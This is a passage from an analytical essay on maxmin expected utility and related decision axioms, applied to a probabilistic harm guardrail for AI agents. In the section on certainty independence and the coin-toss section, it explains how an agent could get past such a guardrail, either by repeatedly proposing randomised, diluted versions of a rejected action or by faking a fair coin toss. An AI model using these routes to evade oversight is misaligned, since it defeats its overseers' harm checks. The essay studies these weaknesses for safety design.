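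The running total keeps K finite even if the original list of models is infinite. Each further model that passes the test multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − η), and the total cannot exceed 1. If the top model has weight 0.6 and η is 0.05, at most ten models can pass.

Unfortunately, the result depends on how finely one divides the models. Suppose C is ten variants that differ in some detail unrelated to harm, each with a weight of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.20. The first variant's weight is only about 0.011 of its running total, and the other variants' fractions are smaller. At η = 0.05 all ten are excluded, and the bound falls from 0.20 to 0.02 although the danger has not changed. The average stays at 0.032. The guarantee still holds, because its limit on η shrinks with the true model's prior weight, and each variant has only a tenth of C's prior weight. But an operator who picked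 η = 0.05 because it looked small would have lost the protection without noticing.

In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, where a near-zero η blocked almost every action, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Their average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a model and all start with equal weight, so with δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires η to be below about 0.00005. With η near 1, the guardrail's bound depended almost entirely on the model with the most weight, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averages over the models, though sometimes the agent earned less and explosions were more frequent. The bound exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the less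 dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large η usually produced a bound that was too low. At practical settings of η, this experiment gives little reason to prefer the maximum over models to the average.

The philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) had proposed a similar procedure decades earlier in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*. The decision maker keeps only the distributions that are reliable enough, then chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility. Reliability here concerns how much information supports a distribution. In their example, Miss Julie considers bets on several tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match very well and expects an even contest, but she knows nothing about the players in the second. She might give each player a probability of ½ in both matches, but only distributions close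 to ½ are reliable for the first match, while many others are also reliable for the second.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the cut-off depend on how much risk the decision maker is willing to take. The rule of Bengio and colleagues uses posterior weight in place of reliability, and its guarantee ties the cut-off to δ. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but it also relies on the posterior to measure how well supported a model is, even though the trustworthiness of the posterior was in doubt. *On the Rationality of Decisions with Unreliable Probabilities* (2018) argues that a generalised version of Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory is the best available approach to a case in which the standard Bayesian method gives no definite answer, though it also raises several challenges to the theory.

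Another way to obtain K is to separate what a person knows from how cautious they are. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) starts with an information set, which contains every distribution that the information allows. The person ranks pairs of an act and an information set, so the ranking covers whether they would rather make the same bet with better information. Two axioms connect K to the information. Under the first, if the information fixes a single distribution, the person goes by its odds alone. Under the second, if one act is at least as good as another under each distribution in the information set, it is at least as good under the whole set. Together with axioms close to the usual ones for maxmin, these imply that the person applies maxmin to a set K inside the information set.

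With some further axioms, K is the information set shrunk towards its centre, and a number ε between 0 and 1 measures the person's aversion to imprecision. The upper probability of harm becomes

(1 − ε) × central probability + ε × highest probability in the information set.

This resembles Ellsberg's weighted rule, with the centre of the set in place of a best estimate. In the three-model example, the information set runs from 0.01 to 0.20 and its centre is 0.105. The bound is about 0.15 with ε = ½ and 0.105 with ε = 0, which is still above the threshold because the centre ignores C's low posterior weight. Without C in the set, the bound would be between 0.015 and 0.02 and every value of ε would lead to permission, so the person's attitude doesn't affect the verdict in this example. The guardrail's η, by contrast, has to reflect both the strength of the evidence against a model and how cautious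 the designers want to be.

### Does the set contain the truth?

The guarantee of Bengio and colleagues treats K as a confidence set, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ when the guarantee's conditions hold. A permitted action can then do harm in two cases. In the first, which has probability at most δ, K no longer contains the true model. In the second, K still contains it, and the harm occurs even though its true probability was at most c. So the probability that the guardrail permits an action and the action does harm is at most c + δ, or 0.10 if both are 0.05.

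The guarantee covers all times at once, so over many actions δ adds to the total risk only once, while c adds to it with every permitted action. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action in their game carried a 0.1 chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds would be about 0.93. For a single action, setting c far below δ helps little, because with c = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 the total is still 0.051.

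The figure c + δ also does not bound the chance of harm once the guardrail has permitted an action, because a very strict guardrail might permit actions mostly when K no longer contains the true model. If it permits one proposal in ten, the same argument only limits the chance of harm from a permitted action to 0.05 + 0.05/0.1, or 0.55.

In the literature on maxmin expected utility, K usually represents a person's beliefs, which theorists infer from the person's choices. These beliefs need not be accurate. Someone whose K contains only A and B can satisfy every axiom even if C is true, in which case the action they permit will do harm with probability 0.20. Gajdos and colleagues note that Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard theory, published in 1989, does not include the person's information in the model. Lim shows that updating the members of a belief set one by one as evidence arrives can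 amount to adding beliefs that the original set excluded, so the set may not stay fixed.

The axioms justify the worst-case rule for a set that describes what a person believes, whereas the theorem's safety guarantee applies to a set that a statistical procedure produces. The designers of a guardrail can use both only if they treat the procedure's output as their own beliefs. They must then act as if the models it discards were impossible, even though the theorem allows a chance of up to δ that one of them is true.

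### Choosing without the worst case

One can accept a credal set and still reject maxmin. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several decision rules that can be used with the same set. Under Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, an act is acceptable if at least one member of K gives it the highest expected utility of all the available acts. Under Walley's maximality, an act is acceptable unless some other act has a higher expected utility under every member of K.

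Some people in Ellsberg's two-urn problem accept slightly worse odds in order to know them, and their choice shows how the rules differ. Suppose you can bet on red from the known urn, where 49 of the 100 balls are red, or on either red or black from the unknown urn. One of the unknown urn's colours always has at least a 50% chance, so the known urn is not the best choice under any distribution and is therefore not E-admissible. It is maximal, though, because neither bet on the unknown urn beats it under every distribution. Maxmin requires you to choose it, since its lowest chance of winning is 0.49 and the lowest chance for each of the others is 0. Anyone who thinks a rational choice must be the best one under some distribution they consider possible will find this hard to accept. Levi compared worst cases only among E-admissible acts.

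The two rules always agree when the only options are permitting and rejecting. In the three-model example, permitting the action has higher expected utility than rejecting it under A and B, but lower under C. Both options are therefore acceptable under either rule, so neither rule settles which one the guardrail should choose. Under maxmin, the guardrail should reject the action, because permitting it has a worst-case expected utility of −3.00 and rejecting it has 0.

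## Maxmin expected utility and its axioms

Walley derived the worst-case formula from prices, and Artzner and colleagues from cash reserves. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) started from preferences between acts, as Savage had, and derived the formula by weakening the independence axiom and adding an axiom about hedging. The 1989 journal version became the standard reference for maxmin expected utility.

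They work in Anscombe and Aumann's setting, where the consequence of an act in each state is a lottery with known odds. To apply this to a guardrail, we can let the state be which plausible model is true. Each model gives an action a definite probability of harm, so the action is an act that leads to a different lottery in each state. In the three-model example, the chance of harm is 0.01 in state A, 0.02 in state B and 0.20 in state C. Each member of the credal set K is then a way of weighting the models. If K contains every possible weighting, it includes the one that puts all the weight on C, so the action's lowest expected utility over K is its expected utility under the worst model, C.

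### The six axioms

We write f ≽ g if a person ranks act f at least as high as act g, f ≻ g if they rank f strictly higher, and f ∼ g if they rank the two equally.

Weak order requires the ranking to be complete (f ≽ g or g ≽ f, for any two acts) and transitive (if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h). A harm bound satisfies this axiom by giving every action a single number. A pair of lower and upper probabilities would not be enough, because an action whose risk lies between 0.01 and 0.20 has no obvious ranking against one whose risk lies between 0.05 and 0.10.

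Certainty independence is the independence axiom restricted to mixtures with constant acts. For any acts f and g, any constant act h, and any λ strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≻ g if and only if λf + (1 − λ)h ≻ λg + (1 − λ)h.

A worst-case rule violates the full independence axiom, which allows h to be any act. Suppose drug a does harm with probability 0.10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, and drug b does the reverse. Both have a worst-case bound of 0.10, so the rule ranks them equally. Full independence then requires it to rank them equally after each is mixed half and half with b. But mixing b with itself leaves the bound at 0.10, while mixing a with b lowers it to 0.05, because the two drugs hedge each other. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it doesn't account for hedging. A constant act can't hedge anything, since it is the same in every state. They also think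 people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily, and so are less likely to reverse their preference.

For a harm bound, the axiom means that if an action is mixed with a lottery that has a known chance of harm, the bound of the mixture is the weighted average of the action's bound and that known chance. For example, if an action with a bound of 0.20 goes ahead only one time in ten, and nothing happens otherwise, the bound must fall to 0.02.

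Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. If f ≻ g ≻ h, there must be some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h.

Suppose f is a benefit, g is nothing happening, and h is a catastrophe. The first half of the axiom then implies that the benefit is worth a small enough chance of the catastrophe. A designer who thinks no chance of human extinction is worth taking, however small, violates continuity, so no ordinary utility function can represent that designer's preferences.

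Under monotonicity, if f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g. So if one action is at most as dangerous as another under every model, it can't have the higher bound. Some natural ways of being cautious violate this axiom. Suppose a guardrail took the average risk over two equally weighted models and added the gap between them as a penalty for disagreement. An action with a risk of 0.10 under both models would score 0.10. Drug a, with a risk of 0.10 under one model and 0 under the other, would score 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, even though it is no more dangerous under either model.

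Uncertainty aversion is the axiom about hedging:

if f ∼ g, then λf + (1 − λ)g ≽ f, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

Under the uncertainty aversion axiom, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either one. For a harm bound, if two actions have the same bound, choosing between them by coin toss gives a bound no higher. An expected utility maximiser also satisfies the axiom, but is always indifferent between the mixture and either act.

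The last axiom, non-degeneracy, requires only that f ≻ g for some pair of acts. A guardrail that assigned the maximum risk to every option, including doing nothing, would violate it.

### The theorem and its proof

For acts with finitely many different consequences, the theorem is an equivalence. A person's preferences satisfy the first five axioms (all but non-degeneracy) if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty, closed and convex set K of probability distributions over the states such that

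f ≽ g if and only if min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)], each minimum taken over all P in K.

Here E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under P, and the utility of a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of their utilities. The distributions need only be finitely additive, which matters only when there are infinitely many states. The function u is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The set K is unique if and only if non-degeneracy also holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) state the same result.

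The proof begins with the constant acts, which are lotteries with known odds. For these acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity imply that every act is as good as some constant act, and we take the utility of that constant act as the original act's value. By monotonicity, this value depends only on the list x of utilities that the act yields in each state, so we can write it as I(x).

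The axioms then give I the following properties, where λ is a positive number and k is a constant added in every state:

- I(λx) = λI(x)
- I(x + k) = I(x) + k
- I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y)

The first two properties follow from certainty independence. For the third, if two lists have the same value, then by uncertainty aversion the list halfway between them is worth at least as much as either, and doubling that list gives the inequality. If the values differ, we can add a constant to the list with the lower value to make them equal, then subtract it at the end. A function with the first and third properties is called superlinear. All three properties, together with monotonicity, are the axioms for coherent risk measures in finance with the signs reversed.

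We still need to find, for each list y, a distribution P under which the expected value of y is exactly I(y) and the expected value of every other list x is at least I(x). If every y has such a P, we can collect them all into K. Every distribution in K then gives y an expected value of at least I(y), and one gives exactly I(y), so I(y) is the minimum expected value of y over K.

To find P, we first shift and rescale y so that I(y) = 1. We then define two sets. The first contains all lists worth more than 1, and it is convex because I is superlinear. The second contains every list that is nowhere higher than 1, every list that is nowhere higher than y, and all mixtures of these. Nothing in the second set is worth more than 1, so the sets don't overlap, and by a standard theorem of geometry a hyperplane separates them. The hyperplane is defined by a weighted sum of the utilities in the different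 states, which is at least 1 on the first set and at most 1 on the second. The weights can't be negative, because lowering a utility never takes a list out of the second set. They add up to 1, because the constant list 1 lies on the border of both sets, so they are probabilities.

With two models, we can draw this on paper. Let harm have utility 0 and no harm utility 1, and let each option's coordinates be its expected utilities under models 1 and 2. Drug a is the point (0.90, 1), drug b is the point (1, 0.90), and the options worth at least 0.90 fill a quadrant with its corner at (0.90, 0.90). The line along the edge through a corresponds to putting all the weight on model 1, and the line along the edge through b to putting it all on model 2. The lines that touch the quadrant only at its corner correspond to the weightings in between.

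### Whose set is it?

Someone who observed enough of a person's choices could work out K. For example, if the person is indifferent between an action and a lottery with a known 0.20 chance of harm, then 0.20 is the action's highest probability of harm in K. But this K summarizes the person's choices and need not list the models that anybody considers plausible. A person might believe that only models A and B are possible, but distrust their own judgement and choose as though C were also in the set. Another might take C seriously but be relaxed about it, and choose as though it carried less weight than it does. The axioms do not separate what these people believe from how cautious they are. Gajdos and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding an information set.

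Gilboa and Schmeidler mention two readings of their result. In the first, it extends Bayesian theory from a single prior to several. In the second, K contains the distributions that a statistical problem does not rule out, and the theorem supports the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended minimising the largest expected loss when no prior is available. The second reading fits a guardrail better, since its designers specify the models in advance. However, the six axioms do not force the K inferred from choices to match a set specified in advance. A Bayesian who averages the three models by their posterior weights satisfies all six, and K then contains only the posterior. Tying K to the plausible models requires further conditions, such as an axiom of caution that favours a default option whenever the models disagree.

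These axioms therefore give the worst-case bound only if K includes every weighting of the plausible models, which means ignoring the posterior weights of the models that survive the cut-off. A smaller set of weightings around the posterior would also satisfy the axioms and would give a bound between the average and the maximum.

### From maxmin to the guardrail

Suppose that K does contain every such weighting, and that all that matters is whether harm occurs, with utility 1 for no harm and 0 for harm. The expected utility of an action under any distribution is then its probability of doing no harm, so

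maxmin value = lowest probability of no harm = 1 − worst-case bound.

A lottery with a known harm probability of c has a maxmin value of 1 − c. The guardrail permits an action when the action's worst-case bound is at most c, or equivalently, when its maxmin value is at least 1 − c. The guardrail therefore permits an action when maxmin ranks it at least as high as this lottery. In the three-model example, the action has a maxmin value of 0.80 and the lottery 0.95, so the guardrail rejects the action.

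The axioms justify this ranking, but it considers only harm. If doing nothing is harmless, an agent with these utilities can never do better than doing nothing. The threshold and the reasons to act must therefore be specified separately. In practice, the guardrail would screen the options, and an agent would choose the permitted action it expected to yield the most reward.

This combination behaves quite differently from a maxmin agent that weighs harms and benefits together. With utilities of 1 for the benefit, −19 for the harm and 0 for nothing, the two agree, since a maxmin agent also accepts the action only if every model puts the risk at 0.05 or less. But suppose the benefit has a utility of 10 and the highest risk is 0.2. The worst-case expected utility is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 19 = 4.2, so the maxmin agent takes the action, but the guardrail still rejects it. If the benefit has a utility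 of only 0.1 and the highest risk is 0.04, the worst-case expected utility is about −0.66, so the maxmin agent declines. The guardrail allows the action, and a reward maximiser takes it for a trivial gain.

No other choice of utilities or models would turn the combination into a maxmin agent, because the combination violates certainty independence. A maxmin agent that ranks an action below doing nothing must also rank any mixture of the two below doing nothing. Suppose the agent proposes to perform the action from the three-model example with probability one quarter, and otherwise to do nothing. The worst-case bound of this proposal is 0.20 / 4 = 0.05, so the guardrail permits it, and the reward maximiser prefers it to doing nothing. But when the agent proposes to perform the same action with certainty, the guardrail rejects it and the agent has to do nothing.

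This is also a practical weakness, because an agent could repeat the diluted proposal until the action came up, and the guardrail would pass it every time. To prevent this, designers could count the risk of all proposals together or have the guardrail reject any proposal that involves chance. The second remedy would also rule out some proposals that the theory recommends.

### A coin toss between two rejected actions

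The two drugs provide such a case. Suppose the rejection threshold c is 0.06.

| Option | Harm under model 1 | Harm under model 2 | Worst-case bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug a | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Reject |
| Drug b | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Reject |
| Fair coin toss between a and b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Permit |

The guardrail rejects each drug on its own but permits a coin toss between them, even though the patient is then certain to receive one of the rejected drugs. When one action is safe exactly when another is dangerous, uncertainty aversion implies that a coin toss between them is at least as good as either action, but most risky actions have no such counterpart.

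This verdict has some merit. If a doctor treats a thousand such patients and tosses a coin for each, about fifty will be harmed whichever model is true. Giving everyone drug a would harm either about a hundred or nobody, depending on which model is true. Someone who wants a guarantee that holds under both models has a reason to prefer the coin.

Still, the coin carries no information about which drug is toxic. Once it has landed, the guardrail would reject the drug the coin selected. An averaging guardrail avoids this problem because the average risk of the toss is halfway between the average risks of the two drugs, so if the toss passes, at least one of the drugs passes on its own. With posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average risks are 0.09 for drug a, 0.01 for drug b and 0.05 for the toss, so drug b is the sensible choice.

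The guardrail should toss the coin itself, because the bound of 0.05 is valid only if the result of the toss is independent of which model is true. An agent that knew which model was true and wanted to do harm could claim to toss a fair coin but deliberately pick the toxic drug.

### Raiffa's argument and the order of events

Raiffa's argument against the Ellsberg choices uses the same device: tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black makes the unknown urn as good as the known one. This calculation is consistent with uncertainty aversion, but it challenges the idea that ambiguity should make a person worse off when they can toss a coin.

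Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, identifies three assumptions behind the coin-toss argument: you can choose the colour, you will accept the result of the toss, and the toss removes the ambiguity. The first does not hold in Ellsberg's problems. The second requires you to accept an ambiguous bet after the coin has landed, even if you would rather switch to the known urn. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, proves that if people can randomise and always stick to the plan that looked best in advance, their choices are indistinguishable from those of expected utility maximisers, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

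The third assumption depends on the order of events. If someone has already drawn the ball, then whichever colour it is, the coin gives you an even chance of having bet on it. If the coin comes first, you face an ambiguous bet on red after heads and an ambiguous bet on black after tails, and at neither point do you know your odds. For the two drugs, the two orders correspond to two ways of calculating the bound:

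model settled first: max over models of (½ × risk of a + ½ × risk of b) = 0.05

coin tossed first: ½ × (max risk of a) + ½ × (max risk of b) = 0.10

The order makes no difference with a single probability distribution, because there is nothing to maximize over. If there are several, the second calculation allows a different distribution to be true after heads than after tails.

In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, an act assigns a lottery to each state, so the state resolves before the lottery. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, think this order restricts ambiguity aversion too much. They reverse it and obtain a theory in which people dislike letting an ambiguous event decide between two bets with known odds. They consider the two orders equally plausible in general and think the choice between them should depend on the application.

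Saito's theory allows for both orders. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly a person believes that randomising removes the ambiguity, and the value of a toss is δ times its value under the first calculation plus 1 − δ times its value under the second. For the two drugs, this gives a bound of 0.05δ + 0.10(1 − δ), which is at most 0.06 only if δ is at least 0.8. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, suggest a possible source of this partial effect. In their model, the person believes that nature chooses a set of distributions before the person moves and picks one distribution from that set afterwards. Randomising protects against the first choice but not the second.

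For the drugs, the first calculation seems right, because their chemistry is fixed before the coin toss and won't change in response. But suppose a and b are delivery routes and the danger is a thief who can watch the van leave. The thief can wait on whichever route the coin selects, so the risk is 0.10 after heads and 0.10 after tails, and the toss doesn't reduce it. Whether a guardrail should give credit for randomising therefore depends on whether the source of the danger can react to the result.

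People's behaviour does not follow the theory closely. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, asked subjects to value bets on a known urn, bets on an unknown urn, and a ticket for the unknown urn whose colour depended on a coin toss. Of the 35 who were averse to ambiguity and valued both colours equally, 6 valued the coin ticket more than a ticket with a fixed colour, 17 valued it the same and 12 less. Only the 12 who valued it less violate the uncertainty aversion axiom directly. The 17 who valued it the same do not fit maxmin either, because a maxmin chooser with these tastes would value the coin ticket as highly as a bet on the known urn.

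People also seem to care little whether the randomising comes before or after the state is settled. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, had subjects choose between a known and an unknown bag, with bets on the unknown bag paying slightly more. When subjects made a single choice, about half preferred the known bag. Others chose once for red and once for blue, and a die decided which choice would count. Betting on the unknown bag both times then works like Raiffa's coin, and only 25% to 29% chose the known bag both times. The figure was similar whether the die was rolled before or after the chips were drawn, so about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects apparently treated the die as a hedge in either order. This agrees with Anscombe and Aumann's assumption that people are indifferent to the order, which Saito (2011) proposed to weaken in *Preference for Randomization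 and Ambiguity Aversion*.

The explanation subjects receive makes a difference, however. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, offered subjects a choice between betting on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100 and betting on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix. Some subjects could also let a coin toss choose their colour for the unknown urn, with a third party tossing the coin after the draw. The toss wins with probability 0.50 whatever the unknown urn contains, so no maxmin chooser who understands it would bet on white from the known urn, which wins with probability 0.49. Short videos explained the toss either by the colour of the ball, noting that the chance of winning was always 50%, or by the side of the coin, noting that the odds were unknown after either result.

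| Explanation | Chose white | Chose the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 26% |
| By colour of the ball | 29% | 67% |
| By side of the coin | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 23% | 55% |

Many people evidently do not see the hedge until somebody explains it, which may account for some of the indifference that Dominiak and Schnedler found. When the toss was not available, 58% of those who had seen both videos bet on white, compared with 45% of those who had seen none, although this difference could be due to chance. Kuzmics and colleagues take the overall pattern as support for theories such as maxmin, since subjects who had seen both videos mostly avoided white when the toss was available and mostly chose it when it was not. However, almost a quarter bet on white even when the toss, a better option, was available.

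### Tests of certainty independence

Certainty independence, the other distinctive axiom, has done worse in tests. In *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023) tested it along with a weaker version that covers only replacing one constant act in a mixture with another while keeping the weights the same. Their subjects' behaviour conflicted with both. They conclude that theories of ambiguity should allow a person's attitude to ambiguity to depend on the chances of winning.

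Certainty independence rules out switching from avoiding ambiguity to seeking it just because the chance of winning is scaled down. Suppose you prefer a bet on the known urn, with an even chance of winning, to a bet on red from the unknown urn. If either bet counts only one time in five and you otherwise lose, your chance of winning is 10% with the known urn and anywhere from 0 to 20% with the unknown one. Both bets have been mixed with the same constant act, so you should still prefer the known urn. Kocher and colleagues found that subjects who were not neutral toward ambiguity mostly avoided it when they had an even chance of a gain but sought it when the chance was 10%. Different people faced the two conditions, so this is not a direct violation of the axiom, but it suggests the kind of switch that the axiom rules out.

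Some violations of certainty independence do not involve ambiguity. The axiom also covers choices between lotteries with known odds, where it amounts to ordinary independence, and people violate that too. The best-known violation is the certainty effect, in which a person prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (2020) reports that the opposite pattern was much more common in the laboratory, with people choosing the gamble over the sure amount but switching to the safer option when both became unlikely.

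These results weaken one argument for the worst-case rule, that it describes the considered preferences of people who make the Ellsberg choices. They are less of a problem for a guardrail. Its bound satisfies certainty independence because, under each model, an action that goes ahead one time in ten does a tenth of the harm on average. If a guardrail's caution varied with the odds, as people's seems to, it might rank one action as safer than another and then reverse the ranking when both had the same 90% chance of cancellation. There seems to be little reason for that reversal, since the cancellation affects both actions equally and is no evidence about which is dangerous.

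## Unanimous judgement, the default option and the axiom of caution

A second derivation of maxmin starts from the comparisons on which all the plausible models agree. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, it therefore ties the credal set K to those models. It is also closer to how a guardrail works, because it gives a default option a special role.

### Bewley's unanimity rule

Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the completeness axiom from expected utility theory. One act is then at least as good as another only if every distribution in K gives it at least as high an expected utility:

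f ≽* g if and only if E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in K.

The star distinguishes this unanimity ranking from the ranking a person finally acts on. The unanimity ranking leaves many pairs unranked. In the three-model example, permitting the action has expected utilities of 0.80, 0.60 and −3.00, and rejecting it has 0 under every model, so neither is unanimously better. The bets on black and on red in the three-colour urn are also unranked, because the urn holds 30 black balls and 0 to 60 red ones, so either bet could be better.

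Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you were indifferent between permitting and rejecting, a small bonus for permitting would make you prefer it. Here, a bonus of 0.10 changes the expected utilities of permitting to 0.90, 0.70 and −2.90, and the two options are still unranked.

The unanimity rule satisfies the full independence axiom, which maxmin violates. Mixing two acts with the same third act scales the difference between their expected utilities by the same factor under every distribution, so it can't change whether the ranking is unanimous. Maxmin violates independence in the two-drug example because it ranks the drugs equally but prefers a mixture that hedges between them, whereas the unanimity rule never ranks the drugs equally. Someone who wants to keep independence can therefore respond to ambiguity by giving up completeness instead.

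But the guardrail still has to permit or refuse an unranked action. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, which says that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. If refusal is the status quo, the guardrail permits an action only when every plausible model favours it. With utilities of 1 for the benefit, 0 for nothing and −19 for the harm, the risk must be below 0.05 under every model, which is the guardrail's own rule apart from ties. So the guardrail's verdicts don't require maxmin, but they do require a reason to favour the status quo. According to a summary of the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the paper's central problem is to make inertia precise and defend its rationality.

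### From unanimity to maxmin

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a person two rankings. The first contains the preferences the person could convince others are right. It may be incomplete, and it takes Bewley's form under axioms that include full independence and a complete ranking of the constant acts. The second contains the choices the person will make, which others cannot convince them are wrong. It is complete because the person eventually has to decide.

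Only the first ranking has to satisfy full independence. If you can prove that f is at least as good as g, the usual argument for independence extends your proof to mixtures of each with h. If you called f and g equal without proof, you have nothing to extend, and you can reasonably change your mind when a mixture turns out to hedge.

Two conditions connect the rankings:

- Consistency: if f ≽* g, then f ≽ g.
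- Caution: if x is a constant act and f ≽* x does not hold, then x ≽ f.

Under caution, a person prefers an uncertain act f to a constant act x only if f is unanimously at least as good as x. The derivation of maxmin is shortest with a slightly stronger version of caution, in which the person strictly prefers x (x ≻ f) whenever f fails this condition. Let m(f) be the lowest expected utility of f over K.

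1. Take a constant act x with a utility of m(f) or less. Every distribution in K gives f at least as much, so f ≽* x, and by consistency f ≽ x.
2. Take a constant act x with a utility above m(f). At least one distribution gives f less than that, so f ≽* x fails, and by caution x ≻ f.
3. The person's preference therefore switches exactly at m(f). By continuity, f is as good as a constant act with utility m(f).
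4. By transitivity, comparing f with g amounts to comparing these two constant acts, so f ≽ g if and only if m(f) ≥ m(g).

With the stronger version of caution, the final ranking need only be complete, transitive and continuous. With the weaker version, Gilboa and colleagues also assume certainty independence, monotonicity and non-degeneracy, which together rule out indifference between constant acts of different value. Uncertainty aversion, the axiom about hedging, follows from caution in both cases, so it isn't assumed separately.

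The same set K appears in both rankings, which fills the gap in the earlier theorem. If a designer counts an action as provably better only when every plausible model favours it, K contains every weighting of those models. The posterior weights then have no further effect, and the worst-case bound follows.

### One premise does most of the work

A guardrail that rejects an action unless it is safe enough under every plausible model follows the axiom of caution, with refusal as the constant act. If the action is safe enough under every plausible model, the guardrail permits it, in line with consistency.

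Consistency is hard to dispute. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) describes it as well accepted, although it restricts it when information arrives in stages. A guardrail with a fixed threshold violates consistency when it rejects an action whose benefit outweighs the risk of harm under every model. Designers might defend this by saying they distrust the estimate of the benefit, which an AI agent may have reasons to exaggerate. But then the benefit is uncertain too, and the models should include that uncertainty.

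Consistency alone does not require using the worst case. An action that is better under every model is also better under their average, so a guardrail that averages the models also satisfies consistency. Gilboa and colleagues note that someone who accepts consistency but not caution may use any smaller set inside K, even a single distribution. Ceron and Vergopoulos interpret caution as requiring as much ambiguity aversion as consistency allows. In the three-model example, an estimated risk of 0.032 satisfies consistency, but caution requires raising it to 0.20.

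Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable when K contains everything the hard evidence allows. They reply that K can be smaller, and that what counts as hard evidence is a matter of judgement, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. The guardrail's plausibility threshold η involves the same kind of judgement, so a designer who finds caution too extreme could raise η. Another option is to weaken the axiom of caution, as Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) do in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*. This yields alpha-maxmin, which gives some weight to the best case.

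### Does caution restate the conclusion?

Because the derivation is so short, a reader could object that the axiom of caution just restates maxmin in other words. Anyone who doubts that one pessimistic model should block an action will doubt the axiom for the same reason.

The axiom covers only comparisons with constant acts, while the theorem ranks every pair of acts. Suppose one act has risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 under models A, B and C, and another has risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. Neither act is constant or unanimously safer, so neither condition compares them directly. But the two conditions, together with transitivity and continuity, imply that the second act is better.

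Frick and colleagues show that a different axiom can replace both conditions. For a guardrail, the axiom is that one action is at least as good as another if it would pass at every threshold at which the other would pass. An action passes at exactly those thresholds that are at least as high as its worst-case bound, so this axiom is even closer to the conclusion than the two conditions are, though it seems innocuous.

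I­n my view the complaint succeeds against the guardrail's verdicts and fails against the full ranking.

The guardrail only chooses between an action and refusal. For that choice, the axiom is the same as the guardrail's rule, so it can't be independent evidence for the rule. Accepting the rule also doesn't commit a designer to maxmin, because the theorem requires caution in comparisons with every constant act, including lotteries with any known chance of harm. A designer could insist on refusal whenever the models disagree and still use averages to compare two risky actions. The case for the guardrail has to rest on the reasons refusal is a good default when the models disagree.

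### When refusing can do harm

Refusal is a good default if its consequences are known, but they often aren't. Suppose the action in the three-model example is an emergency repair to the software that controls a dam. Under model B, the existing fault has a 0.15 chance of causing the same kind of flood as a botched repair would.

| Model | Posterior weight | Harm if repaired | Harm if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
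| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| Worst case | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The guardrail rejects the repair because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.05. But refusing it would fail the same test. If the operators treated the repair as the default and could skip it only when skipping was safe enough under every model, skipping would fail under model B and the repair would go ahead. The verdict now depends on which option someone has labelled the default.

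The axiom of caution can't settle this, since neither option is a constant act. The difficulty comes from the models' disagreement about refusal rather than from the harm itself. If refusal had a 0.25 chance of harm under every model, it would still be a constant act, though a bad one. The repair would then be better under every model, and consistency would require the guardrail to permit it.

Maxmin can still rank the repair against refusal if refusal counts as an act like any other. With the same utilities as before, the repair has a worst-case expected utility of −3.00 and refusal has −2.85, so maxmin narrowly favours refusal. If model B put the risk of refusal at 0.16, refusal would score −3.04 and maxmin would favour the repair. Averaging favours the repair by a wide margin, 0.36 to about −0.86. A guardrail that checks only the proposed action makes none of these comparisons.

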